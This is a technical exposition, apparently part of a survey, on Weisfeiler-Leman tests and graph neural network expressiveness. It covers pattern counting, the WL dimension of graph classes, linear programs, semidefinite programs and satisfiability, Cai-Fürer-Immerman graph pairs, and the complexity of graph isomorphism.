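For tasks such as counting rings in a molecule or cliques in a social network, it is easier to work out the level from the pattern being counted. The theory starts by counting homomorphisms, which are looser than exact copies of the pattern. A homomorphism from a graph F to a graph G maps each node of F to a node of G so that adjacent nodes map to adjacent nodes. Different nodes of F may map to the same node of G. Let hom(F, G) be the number of homomorphisms from F to G.

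If F is a single edge, hom(F, G) is twice the number of edges in G. If F is a path with three nodes, hom(F, G) is the sum of the squared degrees in G, because each end can map to any neighbour of the middle node. If F is a triangle, hom(F, G) is six times the number of triangles in G.

Folklore k-WL separates G and H exactly when hom(F, G) and hom(F, H) differ for some pattern F of treewidth at most k. Zdeněk Dvořák proved this in 2010, and Holger Dell, Martin Grohe and Gaurav Rattan gave another proof in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*. A pattern has treewidth at most k if one can arrange sets of at most k + 1 of its nodes, called bags, in a tree so that each edge of the pattern lies inside some bag and the bags containing any given node form a connected part of the tree.

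Half of the theorem follows from the rule for counting index names. The count hom(F, G) is a sum over all placements of F's nodes in G, with one adjacency factor for each edge of F. If F has treewidth k, then k + 1 index names are enough to write this sum, so folklore k-WL determines its value.

At level 1 the patterns are forests. A tree with e edges has $6\cdot 2^e$ homomorphisms into the 6-cycle and the same number into two disjoint triangles, because in both graphs its first node can map to any of six nodes and each later node to either of two neighbours. The triangle, which has treewidth 2, has 12 homomorphisms into the two triangles but none into the 6-cycle.

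#### From homomorphisms to subgraphs

A subgraph count sub(F, G) is the number of copies of F in G, where different nodes of F must stay different. It equals a weighted sum of homomorphism counts from the homomorphic images of F, which are the graphs we get by merging non-adjacent nodes of F. With $P_s$ for the path on s nodes and $K_s$ for the clique on s nodes, the sum for the four-node path is

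$$\mathrm{sub}(P_4,G)=\tfrac12\left(\hom(P_4,G)-2\hom(P_3,G)+\hom(P_2,G)-\hom(K_3,G)\right)$$

The triangle $K_3$ appears because merging the two ends of the path closes it. For both graphs, the first three terms give 48 − 48 + 12 = 12. The last term subtracts 12 for the two triangles and nothing for the 6-cycle, which leaves no four-node paths in the first graph and six in the second. Counting these paths therefore requires level 2, even though a path is a tree.

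For any pattern graph F, folklore k-WL determines the count sub(F, G) for every G exactly when all homomorphic images of F have treewidth at most k. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* showed that this condition is sufficient, and Neuen (2023) later showed in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width* that it is necessary. The level required to determine the count is therefore the largest treewidth among these images, which Neuen calls the hereditary treewidth of F.

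Apart from isolated nodes, the only patterns level 1 can count are stars and two disjoint edges, and both counts depend only on the node degrees in G.

A pattern needs more than level 2 exactly when we can group its nodes so that the groups form a 4-clique. For a cycle, this grouping gives a closed walk on the clique that uses all six edges. The walk enters each node as often as it leaves, but each node has three edges, so the walk must repeat an edge at every node. Covering all four nodes takes at least two repeated edges, so the walk has at least eight steps. Level 2 can therefore count cycles with up to seven nodes.

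A 4-clique needs level 3, because no two of its nodes can merge and it has treewidth 3. Two graphs with 16 nodes show that level 2 is not enough. One is the rook's graph, whose nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, with two nodes adjacent if they share a row or a column. The other is the Shrikhande graph. In both, every node has six neighbours and every two nodes have two common neighbours, so folklore 2-WL cannot separate them. But Grohe and Neuen point out that the neighbours of a node form two triangles in the rook's graph and a 6-cycle in the Shrikhande graph. Only the rook's graph therefore contains 4-cliques, one for each row and column. The graphs also differ in their number of eight-node paths, with 275,616 in one and 274,560 in the other.

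The rule gives these levels:

| Subgraphs to count | Level |
|---|---|
| stars, two disjoint edges | 1 |
| triangles, cycles with 4 to 7 nodes | 2 |
| paths with 4 to 7 nodes | 2 |
| three, four or five disjoint edges | 2 |
| 4-cliques, cycles with 8 or 9 nodes | 3 |
| cycles with 10 nodes | 4 |
| cliques with s nodes | s − 1 |

The 10-cycle needs level 4 because it can be mapped onto the 5-clique, which has treewidth 4, using each of the clique's ten edges exactly once. No fixed level can count cycles of every length. Counting cycles is easier in graphs without short ones. If the shortest cycle has g nodes, level 2 determines the number of cycles of every length up to 2g + 1. For a molecule whose smallest ring has five atoms, level 2 can therefore count rings of up to 11 atoms.

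Working through all the images by hand is tedious for larger patterns. *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (Matthias Lanzinger and Pablo Barceló, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the level.

#### Induced copies and counts at given nodes

For tasks that combine several counts, the rule in *Counting Answers to Unions of Conjunctive Queries* (2023) is to write the target as a weighted sum of homomorphism counts, remove the terms that cancel, and take the largest treewidth among those that remain.

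An induced copy of a pattern must match the pattern's missing edges as well as its edges, so three nodes of a triangle are not an induced path. To count induced three-node paths, we count all three-node paths and subtract three for each triangle. Having to count triangles raises the level from 1 to 2. For any pattern with s nodes, the corresponding sum always includes the s-clique, so counting induced copies takes level s − 1 however simple the pattern is. A network that counts induced copies of a five-node path needs level 4, whereas level 2 is enough for ordinary copies.

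Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved part of this earlier, in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*. They showed that oblivious k-WL can count induced patterns with k nodes, and that oblivious 2-WL cannot count any connected induced pattern with three or more nodes. They also showed that oblivious k-WL cannot count induced paths with $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes in T rounds. Neuen's theorem gives a stronger limit, since it shows that oblivious k-WL cannot count even induced paths with k + 1 nodes, however many rounds it runs.

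For predictions about particular nodes, *Local WL Invariance and Hidden Shades of Regularity* (2020) extends the sufficient half of the rule to counts in which some nodes of the pattern have fixed places in G. The only change is that one bag must contain all the fixed nodes. For example, a network that scores two people by the number of friends they share has to count three-node paths between two given ends. Both ends must share a bag, which has the same effect as adding an edge between them and turning the path into a triangle. Level 2 is therefore enough for this task, while level 1 is enough to count all three-node paths in the graph.

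#### How large the patterns can get

The pattern theorem might suggest a shortcut, which is to compute homomorphism counts for a list of small patterns and give them to a simple model. This works if the target depends on known patterns. It cannot replace the full test. In November 2026, Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth proved that for every k ≥ 3 there are pairs of graphs with about n nodes that folklore k-WL separates, although every pattern of treewidth at most k that tells them apart has at least

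$$2^{\Omega(n^{k/2})}$$

nodes. The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The best earlier lower bound was only of order $n^{k/2}$, and an upper bound of $2^{O(n^{k+1})}$ by Tim Seppelt limits how much further the new one could rise.

The construction encodes an unsolvable system of equations on two long grids joined by crossings. At each crossing the contradiction can move from one grid to the other, so a pattern that detects it has to branch there, and repeated branching makes the pattern exponentially large. The theorem is about specially built graphs and does not imply that typical pairs of graphs need huge patterns.

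Restricting the shape of the patterns can also reduce their power to separate graphs. *Homomorphism Tensors and Linear Equations* (Grohe, Rattan and Seppelt, 2021) proved that, for every d, trees of maximum degree d separate fewer graphs than all trees do. Any list of such trees, however long, is therefore weaker than colour refinement. Other restricted classes of patterns describe the power of networks that need less computation.

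*A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues, 2026) goes in the opposite direction and allows dense patterns, including cliques of every size. Its test colours k-tuples of sets of nodes instead of k-tuples of nodes. For any given level of the ordinary test, the new test with k = 2 separates some pairs of graphs that the ordinary test misses at that level. The new test takes time $4^{kn}$ up to a polynomial factor, so it is a theoretical tool and not a practical design for a network.

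### Using what the input graphs have in common

Often nobody knows which patterns determine the target, as with the toxicity of a molecule. An upper bound on the WL dimension of the input graphs then gives a safe choice of k, because a level that identifies every graph in the dataset is enough for any prediction about whole graphs.

Grohe and Neuen collect most of the known bounds. The table also includes two measures that cover dense graphs, rank width and twin-width. Rank width, defined below, is small for some graphs with very many edges. Twin-width measures how far a graph is from one that shrinks to a single node by repeatedly merging nodes with the same neighbours. *Weisfeiler-Leman on graphs of small twin-width* (2026) gives the bounds for twin-width.

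| Class of graphs | WL dimension |
|---|---|
| forests | 1 |
| interval graphs (nodes are intervals on a line, adjacent if they overlap) | 2 |
| treewidth at most k | at most k |
| planar graphs | 2 or 3 |
| graphs that fit on a surface of Euler genus g without crossings | at most 4g + 3 |
| any class that excludes a fixed minor | bounded |
| rank width at most k, for k ≥ 1 | at most 3k + 1 |
| twin-width 1 | at most 3 |
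| twin-width 2 or 3 | open whether bounded |
| twin-width 4 | unbounded |
| graphs in which all nodes have degree 3 | unbounded |

A minor of a graph is any graph obtained from it by deleting nodes or edges and contracting edges. Planar graphs, for example, exclude the 5-clique as a minor. Grohe's theorem guarantees that some level is enough for each class of graphs that excludes a minor, but the table's specific bounds are more useful for choosing a network. The last row shows that low degree alone does not limit the level needed, which matters for molecules because their atoms have few bonds.

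Decalin and bicyclopentyl, the two molecules that colour refinement does not distinguish, both have treewidth 2. By the third row of the table, a level 2 network can separate each of them from every other graph. A practitioner could compute the treewidth of every molecule in a dataset and use the largest value as a safe level, or use 3 if all the molecules are planar. This level may be higher than necessary. For example, decaprismane and dodecahedrane are planar, so level 3 is sufficient by the table, but level 2 already separates them because their shortest cycles differ in length.

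Treewidth is a poor guide for dense graphs, since a clique with n nodes has treewidth n − 1. Rank width is a better guide. It is defined by splitting the node set in two, then splitting the parts again until only single nodes remain. Each part has a 0/1 matrix of adjacencies between its nodes and the rest of the graph, and this matrix has a rank modulo 2. The rank width is the largest of these ranks, for the splitting that makes the largest rank as small as possible. A clique has rank width 1 because every such matrix contains only ones.

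*Decomposition Profiles and Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension for Graphs of Bounded Rank Width* (Kalampakas, October 2026) lowered the upper bound on the dimension of graphs of rank width r to 3r + 1. Grohe and Neuen had proved a bound of 3r + 4, which Levet, Rombach and Sieger then lowered to 3r + 3. For rank width 1, the level known to suffice therefore falls from 6 to 4. The bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor, because for every r ≥ 4 some graphs of rank width at most r have dimension at least r/2, rounded down. Even level 4 requires colouring 4-tuples of nodes, so this progress matters more for theory than for building networks.

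### Linear programs

Optimisation problems are a good test of these ideas because the target has an exact definition. A linear program minimises $c^\top x$ over vectors x ≥ 0 that satisfy Ax = b. The usual graph has a node for each variable, labelled with its entry of c, and a node for each constraint, labelled with its entry of b. An edge joins a variable to each constraint in which it has a nonzero coefficient, and that coefficient is the edge's weight.

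Level 1 is enough for linear programs, which we can prove by averaging. Take an optimal solution and replace each variable's value with the average over all variables of the same colour. In the stable colouring, constraints of the same colour have the same coefficients on the variables of each colour, and variables of the same colour have the same coefficients in the constraints of each colour. The left-hand side of each constraint therefore becomes the average of the old left-hand sides over all constraints of its colour. Those old left-hand sides all equal the same entry of b, so the new values still satisfy every constraint. The objective doesn't change, because variables of the same colour have the same entry of c.

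Averaging the values of variables of the same colour never increases the sum of squares. The optimal solution with the smallest sum of squares is unique, so it must already give equal values to variables of the same colour. If colour refinement cannot separate two linear programs, this solution gives each colour the same value in both.

The level a task needs can depend on the choice of target. In the problem of minimising $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the solution (1, 0) is optimal, but no message-passing network can return it, because both variables have the same colour. A message-passing network can return (½, ½), the optimal solution with the smallest sum of squares.

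### Semidefinite programs

In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a symmetric n × n matrix X. The objective and constraints are linear in its entries, as before, but X must also be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This condition depends on all the entries together, so averaging over colours no longer works.

In *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs*, Qian and Morris (2026) compared three tests on a graph with one node for each entry of the matrix X and one for each constraint. The first is colour refinement. The second adds the row and column multisets of the oblivious pair test, and the third adds the joint pairs of the folklore test. They proved that the first two can give the same colour to entries that differ in the optimal matrix. Entries that get the same colour in the third test are equal in the optimal matrix with the smallest sum of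 squares.

The proof follows a standard iterative solver and shows that the folklore colours determine every number the solver computes. One step replaces a symmetric matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one. The result is a polynomial in the original matrix. Evaluating it takes matrix products, which the folklore rule can compute but the oblivious rule cannot.

The experiments include max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Its semidefinite version has one matrix entry for each pair of nodes. Qian and Morris trained on random graphs with 100 nodes and on a harder set in which every node has degree 10. The gap in the table is the relative error of the objective after replacing the prediction with the nearest positive semidefinite matrix.

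| Network built on | Squared error, random | Squared error, regular | Gap, random | Gap, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour refinement | 0.216 | 0.221 | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| oblivious pair test | 0.119 | 0.221 | 13.7% | 24.7% |
| folklore pair test | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Edge Transformer | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.16% | 0.13% |

On regular graphs, the oblivious network does no better than message passing, while both networks with the power of the folklore test are accurate. Comparing only the objective values would have hidden much of this difference. Before its predictions were moved to a positive semidefinite matrix, the message-passing network had a gap of only 1.3% on random graphs, because the predictions had nearly the right objective value but were far from valid solutions.

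The predictions can also give a conventional solver a better starting point, which cut its running time by 11.3% to 80.7% on 13 max-cut problems from a public library. However, the network had trained on those same 13 problems, so these results show that it can fit them but don't establish that it would speed up the solver on new problems.

### Boolean satisfiability

A satisfiability problem consists of clauses, each a list of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Solving it means deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. Peltonen and Wattenhofer represent the problem as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause. One type of edge joins each clause to its literals, and a second type joins each literal to its negation.

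One example has three variables and requires $x_1 = x_3$, $x_1 \neq x_2$ and $x_2 \neq x_3$. Two clauses express each requirement, such as $(x_1 \vee x_2)$ and $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$ for $x_1 \neq x_2$. The formula is satisfiable, but changing the last requirement to $x_2 = x_3$ makes it unsatisfiable. Drawing each clause as an edge between its two literals turns the satisfiable formula into a 6-cycle and the unsatisfiable one into two triangles. Level 2 can distinguish these two graphs, although colour refinement cannot.

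No fixed level can distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in every case. Peltonen and Wattenhofer proved that for every n there are two formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that oblivious n-WL cannot separate. Each formula has a number of variables and clauses proportional to n, with at most three literals per clause. The proof builds the formulas from a family of graph pairs in which every fixed level fails to separate some pair.

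Setting variables one at a time, as many solvers do, does not remove the limit. If oblivious k-WL cannot separate two formulas and a solver sets at most ⌊k/2⌋ − 1 variables in the first, some matching choice in the second leaves two formulas that colour refinement still cannot separate.

The level a problem needs doesn't measure how hard the problem is to compute. Satisfiability remains NP-complete for formulas with planar graphs, so a fast algorithm for these formulas would give fast algorithms for many other hard problems. Yet level 3 identifies every planar graph, so a network of that level can in principle give the right answer for every planar formula up to a fixed size. The theorem gives no useful bound on how large that network must be.

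To measure how much expressive power real formulas need, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas and forced all literals of the same colour to have the same truth value. If the formula then has no solution, no message-passing network can output a satisfying assignment in one pass. Almost all random formulas passed this test, usually after three or four rounds of colour refinement, but only 234 of 448 formulas from the International SAT Competition did. Networks trained and tested on random formulas may therefore look more capable than they would be in industry.

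Not all of the 214 failures require a higher level. Replacing every literal in the satisfiable three-variable formula by its negation leaves the formula unchanged, so $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ get the same colour at every level, even though exactly one of them must be true. Level 2 distinguishes this formula from its unsatisfiable partner, but no level lets a network output a solution unless something else, such as random initial features or a first variable set by hand, breaks the tie.

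## Graph pairs that defeat every fixed level

For every k, some non-isomorphic graphs get the same colour counts from folklore k-WL, and the limit on satisfiability rests on this more general fact. At level 1, any two non-isomorphic regular graphs of the same size and degree form such a pair. At level 2, so do any two non-isomorphic strongly regular graphs with the same parameters. From level 3 on, such pairs are hard to find, and the standard ones come from Cai, Fürer and Immerman's 1992 construction.

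### Strongly regular graphs

A graph is strongly regular with parameters (n, d, λ, μ) if it has n nodes, every node has d neighbours, every two adjacent nodes have λ common neighbours, and every two non-adjacent nodes have μ. Two disjoint triangles together form a strongly regular graph with parameters (6, 2, 1, 0). The 6-cycle is regular but not strongly regular, because nodes two steps apart have one common neighbour and opposite nodes have none.

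Folklore 2-WL cannot separate two strongly regular graphs with equal parameters. The proof shows by induction that in every round, and in both graphs alike, the colour of a pair (u, v) depends only on whether u and v are equal, adjacent or non-adjacent. At the start the colour is exactly this type. In the next round, the pair collects one vector for each node w. By the induction hypothesis, that vector depends only on the types of (w, v) and (u, w), so it is enough to count the nodes w of each kind:

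| Nodes w | u and v adjacent | u and v non-adjacent |
|---|---|---|
| u and v themselves | 2 | 2 |
| adjacent to both | λ | μ |
| adjacent to u only | d − 1 − λ | d − μ |
| adjacent to v only | d − 1 − λ | d − μ |
| adjacent to neither | n − 2d + λ | n − 2 − 2d + μ |

If u = v, the update counts u itself, its d neighbours and the n − 1 − d other nodes. The parameters fix all these numbers, so no type splits. In every round, the three types in both graphs contain n equal pairs, nd adjacent pairs and n(n − 1 − d) non-adjacent pairs.

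The 4 × 4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, the pair that showed why level 2 cannot count 4-cliques, both have the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). Folklore 2-WL should therefore stop at once on either graph, with classes of 16, 96 and 144 pairs. Grohe and Neuen describe the nodes of the Shrikhande graph as pairs (x, y) of integers modulo 4, with two nodes adjacent if they differ by (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1) in either direction. The neighbours of (0, 0) form the 6-cycle (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 3), (3, 3), (3, 0).

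In the rook's graph, the neighbours of a node form two triangles instead, so the running example of a 6-cycle and two triangles reappears inside every neighbourhood. Folklore 2-WL separates the two when they are the whole input, but here it would have to fix one node while comparing pairs of that node's neighbours, which requires triples. The rook's graph has eight 4-cliques, one for each row and column, while the Shrikhande graph has none.

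Eigenvalues, which do separate the 6-cycle from the two triangles, are no help with this pair. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours and every two nodes share two, so the adjacency matrix A satisfies

$$A^2 = 4I + 2J$$

where I is the identity and J the matrix of ones. This equation and the zeros on the diagonal of A force the eigenvalues 6 (once), 2 (six times) and −2 (nine times) in both graphs.

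Level 2 misses some very basic properties. One is vertex-transitivity, which means that some symmetry carries any given node to any other. *The Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm and Recognition of Graph Properties* (2020) shows that folklore 2-WL cannot always tell a vertex-transitive graph from one that is not. Its example uses the Paley graph on the numbers modulo 29, which joins two numbers if their difference is a nonzero square. This graph has parameters (29, 14, 6, 7), and another graph with the same parameters is not vertex-transitive. Such failures are rare even among regular graphs, however, because folklore 2-WL identifies almost all regular graphs.

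A lower level of the test can separate a hard pair if it runs on transformed versions of the graphs. The line graph of G has a node for each edge of G and joins two nodes if their edges share an end. In *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, Yang (2026) proves that the test with the power of folklore 2-WL separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph when it runs on their line graphs. If two edges of G have no common end, their common neighbours in the line graph are the edges of G that join an end of one to an end of the other. There are at most four of these, and there are four exactly when the two edges lie in a 4-clique. Each 4-clique contains six ordered pairs of such edges, so one round finds 48 ordered pairs with four common neighbours in the rook's graph and none in the Shrikhande graph.

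### The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction

Strongly regular graphs stop being a problem at level 3 in this example. To defeat higher levels one needs pairs whose difference involves more nodes at once. The construction makes such a pair from any connected graph, the base graph. The compact version below is the one that Neuen uses, following David Roberson:

1. For each base node v, create a node (v, S) for every set S that contains an even number of the edges at v. The empty set counts as even.
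2. Join (v, S) to (u, T) if v and u are adjacent in the base graph and S and T agree on the edge between them, meaning that both contain it or neither does.
3. For the second graph, pick one base node and give it the sets with an odd number of edges instead. Join the nodes by the same rule.

The nodes that come from v are v's gadget, and the odd gadget in the second graph is the twist.

If the base graph is a triangle, every base node has two edges, so an even gadget has two nodes, one for the empty set and one for the full set of both edges. In the untwisted graph, the three empty sets form one triangle and the three full sets form another. Twisting node 1 replaces the sets in its gadget with the two single-edge sets, {12} and {13}. The set {12} agrees with the full set at node 2 and the empty set at node 3, while {13} agrees with the empty set at node 2 and the full set at node 3. This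 joins the two triangles into a 6-cycle, so the running example is a Cai-Fürer-Immerman pair.

*Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* (Chen, Flum and Liu, 2025) draws the 1992 version of this case as two cycles, one on each face of a paper strip. The twist turns the strip into a Möbius strip, which has only one face, and the two cycles become one.

### From the 4-clique to the rook's graph

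Let the base graph be the complete graph on four nodes, $K_4$. Each base node has three edges, so its even sets are the empty set and the three pairs of edges, and its odd sets are the three single edges and the set of all three. Every gadget has four nodes whether it uses even or odd sets, so both graphs have 16 nodes. A node (v, S) agrees with exactly two of the four sets at each of the three other base nodes, so it has degree 6.

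Every pair of nodes also has exactly two common neighbours. Two nodes in the same gadget are not adjacent, and their sets differ in exactly two edges, so they agree on one edge vu. Their common neighbours are the two nodes at u that agree with both of them on vu. For two nodes in different gadgets, at v and u, a common neighbour must lie in one of the two remaining gadgets. At each remaining base node w, the sets at v and u determine whether the common neighbour's set contains the edges wv and wu, and the required parity determines the third edge. Each remaining gadget therefore contains one common neighbour. The argument holds whichever gadgets are even, so both graphs are strongly regular with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), and folklore 2-WL cannot separate them.

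Counting 4-cliques shows that the two graphs are not isomorphic. Nodes of the same gadget are never adjacent, so a 4-clique takes one set from each gadget, and the four sets agree on all six base edges. Each 4-clique therefore corresponds to a set F of base edges, and the set it takes from each gadget consists of the edges of F at that base node. In the untwisted graph, F must have an even number of edges at every node. $K_4$ has eight such sets, namely the empty set, its four triangles and its three 4-cycles, so the untwisted graph has eight 4-cliques. In the twisted graph, F would need an odd number of edges at exactly one node, which would make the sum of these numbers over all four nodes odd. But the sum counts every edge of F twice, so it must be even, and the twisted graph has no 4-cliques.

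*Strongly regular configurations* (2021) treats the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph as the only two graphs with the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), so, given the clique counts, the untwisted graph is the rook's graph and the twisted one is the Shrikhande graph.

### Why a larger base graph defeats a larger k

If the twist is at base node u and a path in the base graph connects u to v, an isomorphism can move the twist to v. For every base node on the path, it changes each set in that node's gadget by adding the path's edges at that node if the set lacks them and removing them if it has them. At a node inside the path this changes two edges, so even sets stay even. At u and v it changes one edge, so the sets at u become even and those at v become odd. Adjacent nodes remain adjacent because both ends of an edge change together. Everything off the path stays the same. By the same argument, two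 twists cancel, so up to isomorphism a connected base graph gives only two graphs, one for an even number of twists and one for an odd number.

In the pebble game for folklore k-WL, Spoiler has k + 1 pairs of pebbles and must leave no free gadget for the twist to detect it. Duplicator survives as long as the twist sits in a gadget without pebbles, because the two graphs are the same outside that gadget. On $K_4$, three pebbles leave at least one gadget free, and when Spoiler moves a pebble towards the twist, Duplicator shifts the twist along an edge to a free gadget. With four pebbles, Spoiler can mark a 4-clique in the untwisted graph, and the twisted graph has none.

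For a general base graph, Neuen turns this into a pursuit game. Cops occupy some nodes of the graph, and a robber runs along its edges at any speed but cannot pass a cop. In each turn, one cop leaves for a new node, and the robber sees where that cop will land and may run before it arrives. A graph has treewidth at most k exactly when k + 1 cops can catch the robber. Duplicator treats the pebbled gadgets as cops and the twist as the robber. When Spoiler lifts a pebble, Duplicator works out, for each base node v, where the robber would run if the cop landed on v, moves the twist along that route, and matches the nodes of v's gadget accordingly. The route avoids the remaining pebbles, so the earlier matches stay valid.

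If the base graph has treewidth at least k + 1, the robber escapes k + 1 cops and folklore k-WL fails. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for the 1992 version, so the lowest level that separates a pair equals the treewidth of its base graph. For complete base graphs the compact version gives these pairs, where s is the number of base nodes:

| Base graph | Nodes | Degree | Cliques of size s, untwisted and twisted | Lowest level that separates |
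|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_3$ | 6 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| $K_4$ | 16 | 6 | 8 and 0 | 3 |
| $K_5$ | 40 | 16 | 64 and 0 | 4 |
| $K_6$ | 96 | 40 | 1,024 and 0 | 5 |
| $K_s$ | $s\,2^{s-2}$ | $(s-1)\,2^{s-3}$ | $2^{(s-1)(s-2)/2}$ and 0 | s − 1 |

The table proves that the hierarchy is strict, since for every k, folklore (k+1)-WL distinguishes some pair of graphs that folklore k-WL does not. However, the size of these graphs grows exponentially with the level, so these pairs alone don't rule out that a level such as log n is always enough.

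Cai and his co-authors used expanders as base graphs. These are graphs with few edges in which every large set of nodes still has many edges leaving it. An expander with m nodes of degree 3 has treewidth proportional to m. The compact construction turns it into two graphs, each with 4m nodes of degree 6. The original gadget also has two link nodes for each base edge at v, one for "the edge is in the set" and one for "it is not". It therefore has ten nodes for a base node of degree 3, and every node of the resulting graph again has degree 3. In both constructions, the level needed grows linearly with the number of nodes, so even graphs of degree 3 have unbounded WL dimension.

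The 1992 construction gave the gadgets different colours. These distinguish the gadgets but don't make the two graphs easier to tell apart, because moving the twist never takes a node out of its gadget. Input features that reveal which base node each node came from therefore don't help a network distinguish the graphs. The usual method of removing the colours replaced them with extra subgraphs. This increased the number of nodes from order k to order k², so it proved only that the level must grow like the square root of n. Chen and colleagues show that the colours can be deleted without replacement while keeping the linear bound.

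*Homomorphism counting for immersion-closed classes is not isomorphism* (Jiménez, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof that no fixed level suffices, using pattern counts instead of games. Roberson had shown that a pattern has different homomorphism counts in the two graphs over $K_s$ only if some part of it has a certain colouring with s colours. In this colouring, adjacent nodes have different colours, and each node's numbers of neighbours in the other colours are either all odd (an odd node) or all even (an even node). Each colour also has an odd number of odd nodes. Jiménez and colleagues prove that a graph with such a colouring has treewidth at least s − 1, so patterns of smaller treewidth have equal counts in both graphs. These are the patterns that folklore (s−2)-WL can count, so it cannot distinguish the two graphs.

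Applying a fixed transformation to the input graph does not avoid the limit either. Yang's test, which runs folklore 2-WL on the line graph, separates a pair built on $K_5$ that folklore 3-WL cannot. However, it fails on a pair built from two combinatorial designs on 13 points, which folklore 3-WL separates. The test compares three edges at a time. Three edges have six ends, so six index names suffice, and the test is no stronger than folklore 5-WL on the original graph. It therefore cannot separate the pair over $K_7$, which has 224 nodes in each graph.

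### Parity and linear algebra

What these pairs hide is a system of linear equations over the two numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Give each base edge e a variable $x_e$, which is 1 if e belongs to the chosen sets at its two ends. The system has one equation for each base node v:

$$\sum_{e \text{ at } v} x_e = b_v$$

In the untwisted graph every $b_v$ is 0, and in the twisted graph exactly one is 1. Adding all the equations cancels every variable, because each edge has two ends. The sum is 0 = 0 for the untwisted graph and 0 = 1 for the twisted one. *A construction of pairs of graphs with applications to homomorphism counting* applies these equations to any pattern, dividing the homomorphisms from it into groups that correspond to solutions of linear systems. The systems for the two graphs have the same coefficients, but the right-hand sides are all zero for the untwisted graph, so the pattern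 never has fewer homomorphisms to it than to the twisted graph.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations to remove variables, finds the contradiction in polynomial time. Local refinement misses it because it appears only when all the equations are combined. If we drop any one equation, the rest have a solution, because we can move the twist to the base node whose equation is gone. Elimination stores sums of equations, which can involve very many variables. In an expander, the sum of the equations at about half the base nodes contains the variables for all the edges between the two halves. A tuple's colour cannot record a relation among that many variables, because each update only compares how k + 1 nodes fit together. If the base graph has small treewidth, we can combine the equations along its tree of bags while keeping track of only a few variables at a time, so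 a low level is enough.

An algorithm that receives only the finished graph must also recognise the gadgets. Chen and colleagues describe a polynomial-time procedure that accepts the untwisted graphs of the 1992 version and rejects the twisted ones, even without colours. An older, general method also works for pairs of degree 3. In the 1980s, Eugene Luks showed how to use permutation groups to test isomorphism of bounded-degree graphs in polynomial time.

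Colours can also separate these pairs if the algorithm chooses which tuples to colour. The algorithm in *Deep Weisfeiler Leman* (Grohe, Schweitzer and Wiebking, 2020) runs folklore 2-WL, creates new nodes only for pairs of a selected colour, and repeats on the enlarged graph. It may also contract connected parts to keep the graph small. It separates all Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs in polynomial time, so it is strictly stronger than every fixed level. One of the paper's examples places a hard pair of about k nodes among roughly $2^{k\log k}$ isolated nodes. The ordinary test must colour long tuples from the whole graph, although only the tuples inside the small part matter.

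As of 2020, all known families that defeat every fixed level were variations on this construction, and so were the hardest known inputs for practical isomorphism programs. Those programs typically give one node its own colour, run colour refinement, and branch over the choices of node. Daniel Neuen and Pascal Schweitzer proved that such a search takes exponential time on some graphs, even if a higher fixed level of the test replaces colour refinement.

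### The complexity of graph isomorphism

Folklore k-WL runs in time $O(n^{k+1}\log n)$, so if some fixed level identified all graphs, it would decide graph isomorphism in polynomial time. The Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs rule out this approach, but graph isomorphism may still have a polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has found one or proved the problem NP-complete.

The best algorithms combine refinement with permutation groups. Babai's algorithm of 2015 uses the test at a level that grows logarithmically with n, and an analysis by Harald Helfgott of its corrected version gives the running time $\exp(O((\log n)^3))$. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, improved this to

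$$n^{O(\log n)} = \exp\left(O((\log n)^2)\right)$$

Their algorithm is deterministic and takes time $n^{O(\log d)}$ on graphs of maximum degree d, which is polynomial for every fixed d. Like Babai's, it describes the remaining ways to match the nodes by a group of permutations and tests small sets of labels for leftover symmetry. Babai's method also solves auxiliary problems. The new algorithm passes the current decomposition on to these problems, so solving them never involves symmetry that an earlier step removed, and this allows tests of constant size. Du had announced the same bound for general graphs in an earlier preprint, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz give an infinite family of inputs on which one of the preprint's steps fails.

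The 1992 graphs need a level proportional to n, yet a linear-time algorithm can put each of them into a standard form. If a graph has a high WL dimension, colouring short tuples is the wrong method for it, but another method may still be fast.

### Computing a graph's WL dimension

A lower k requires less computation, so it would be useful to compute the dimension of each input graph and choose k accordingly. Lichter, Raßmann and Schweitzer (2024), in *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension*, prove that deciding whether a graph has dimension at most k is NP-hard when k is part of the input. The proof uses the hard pairs, whose dimension depends on the treewidth of the base graph. Computing treewidth is NP-hard even if all nodes have degree 3. The dimension problem stays NP-hard for coloured graphs with at most four nodes of each colour.

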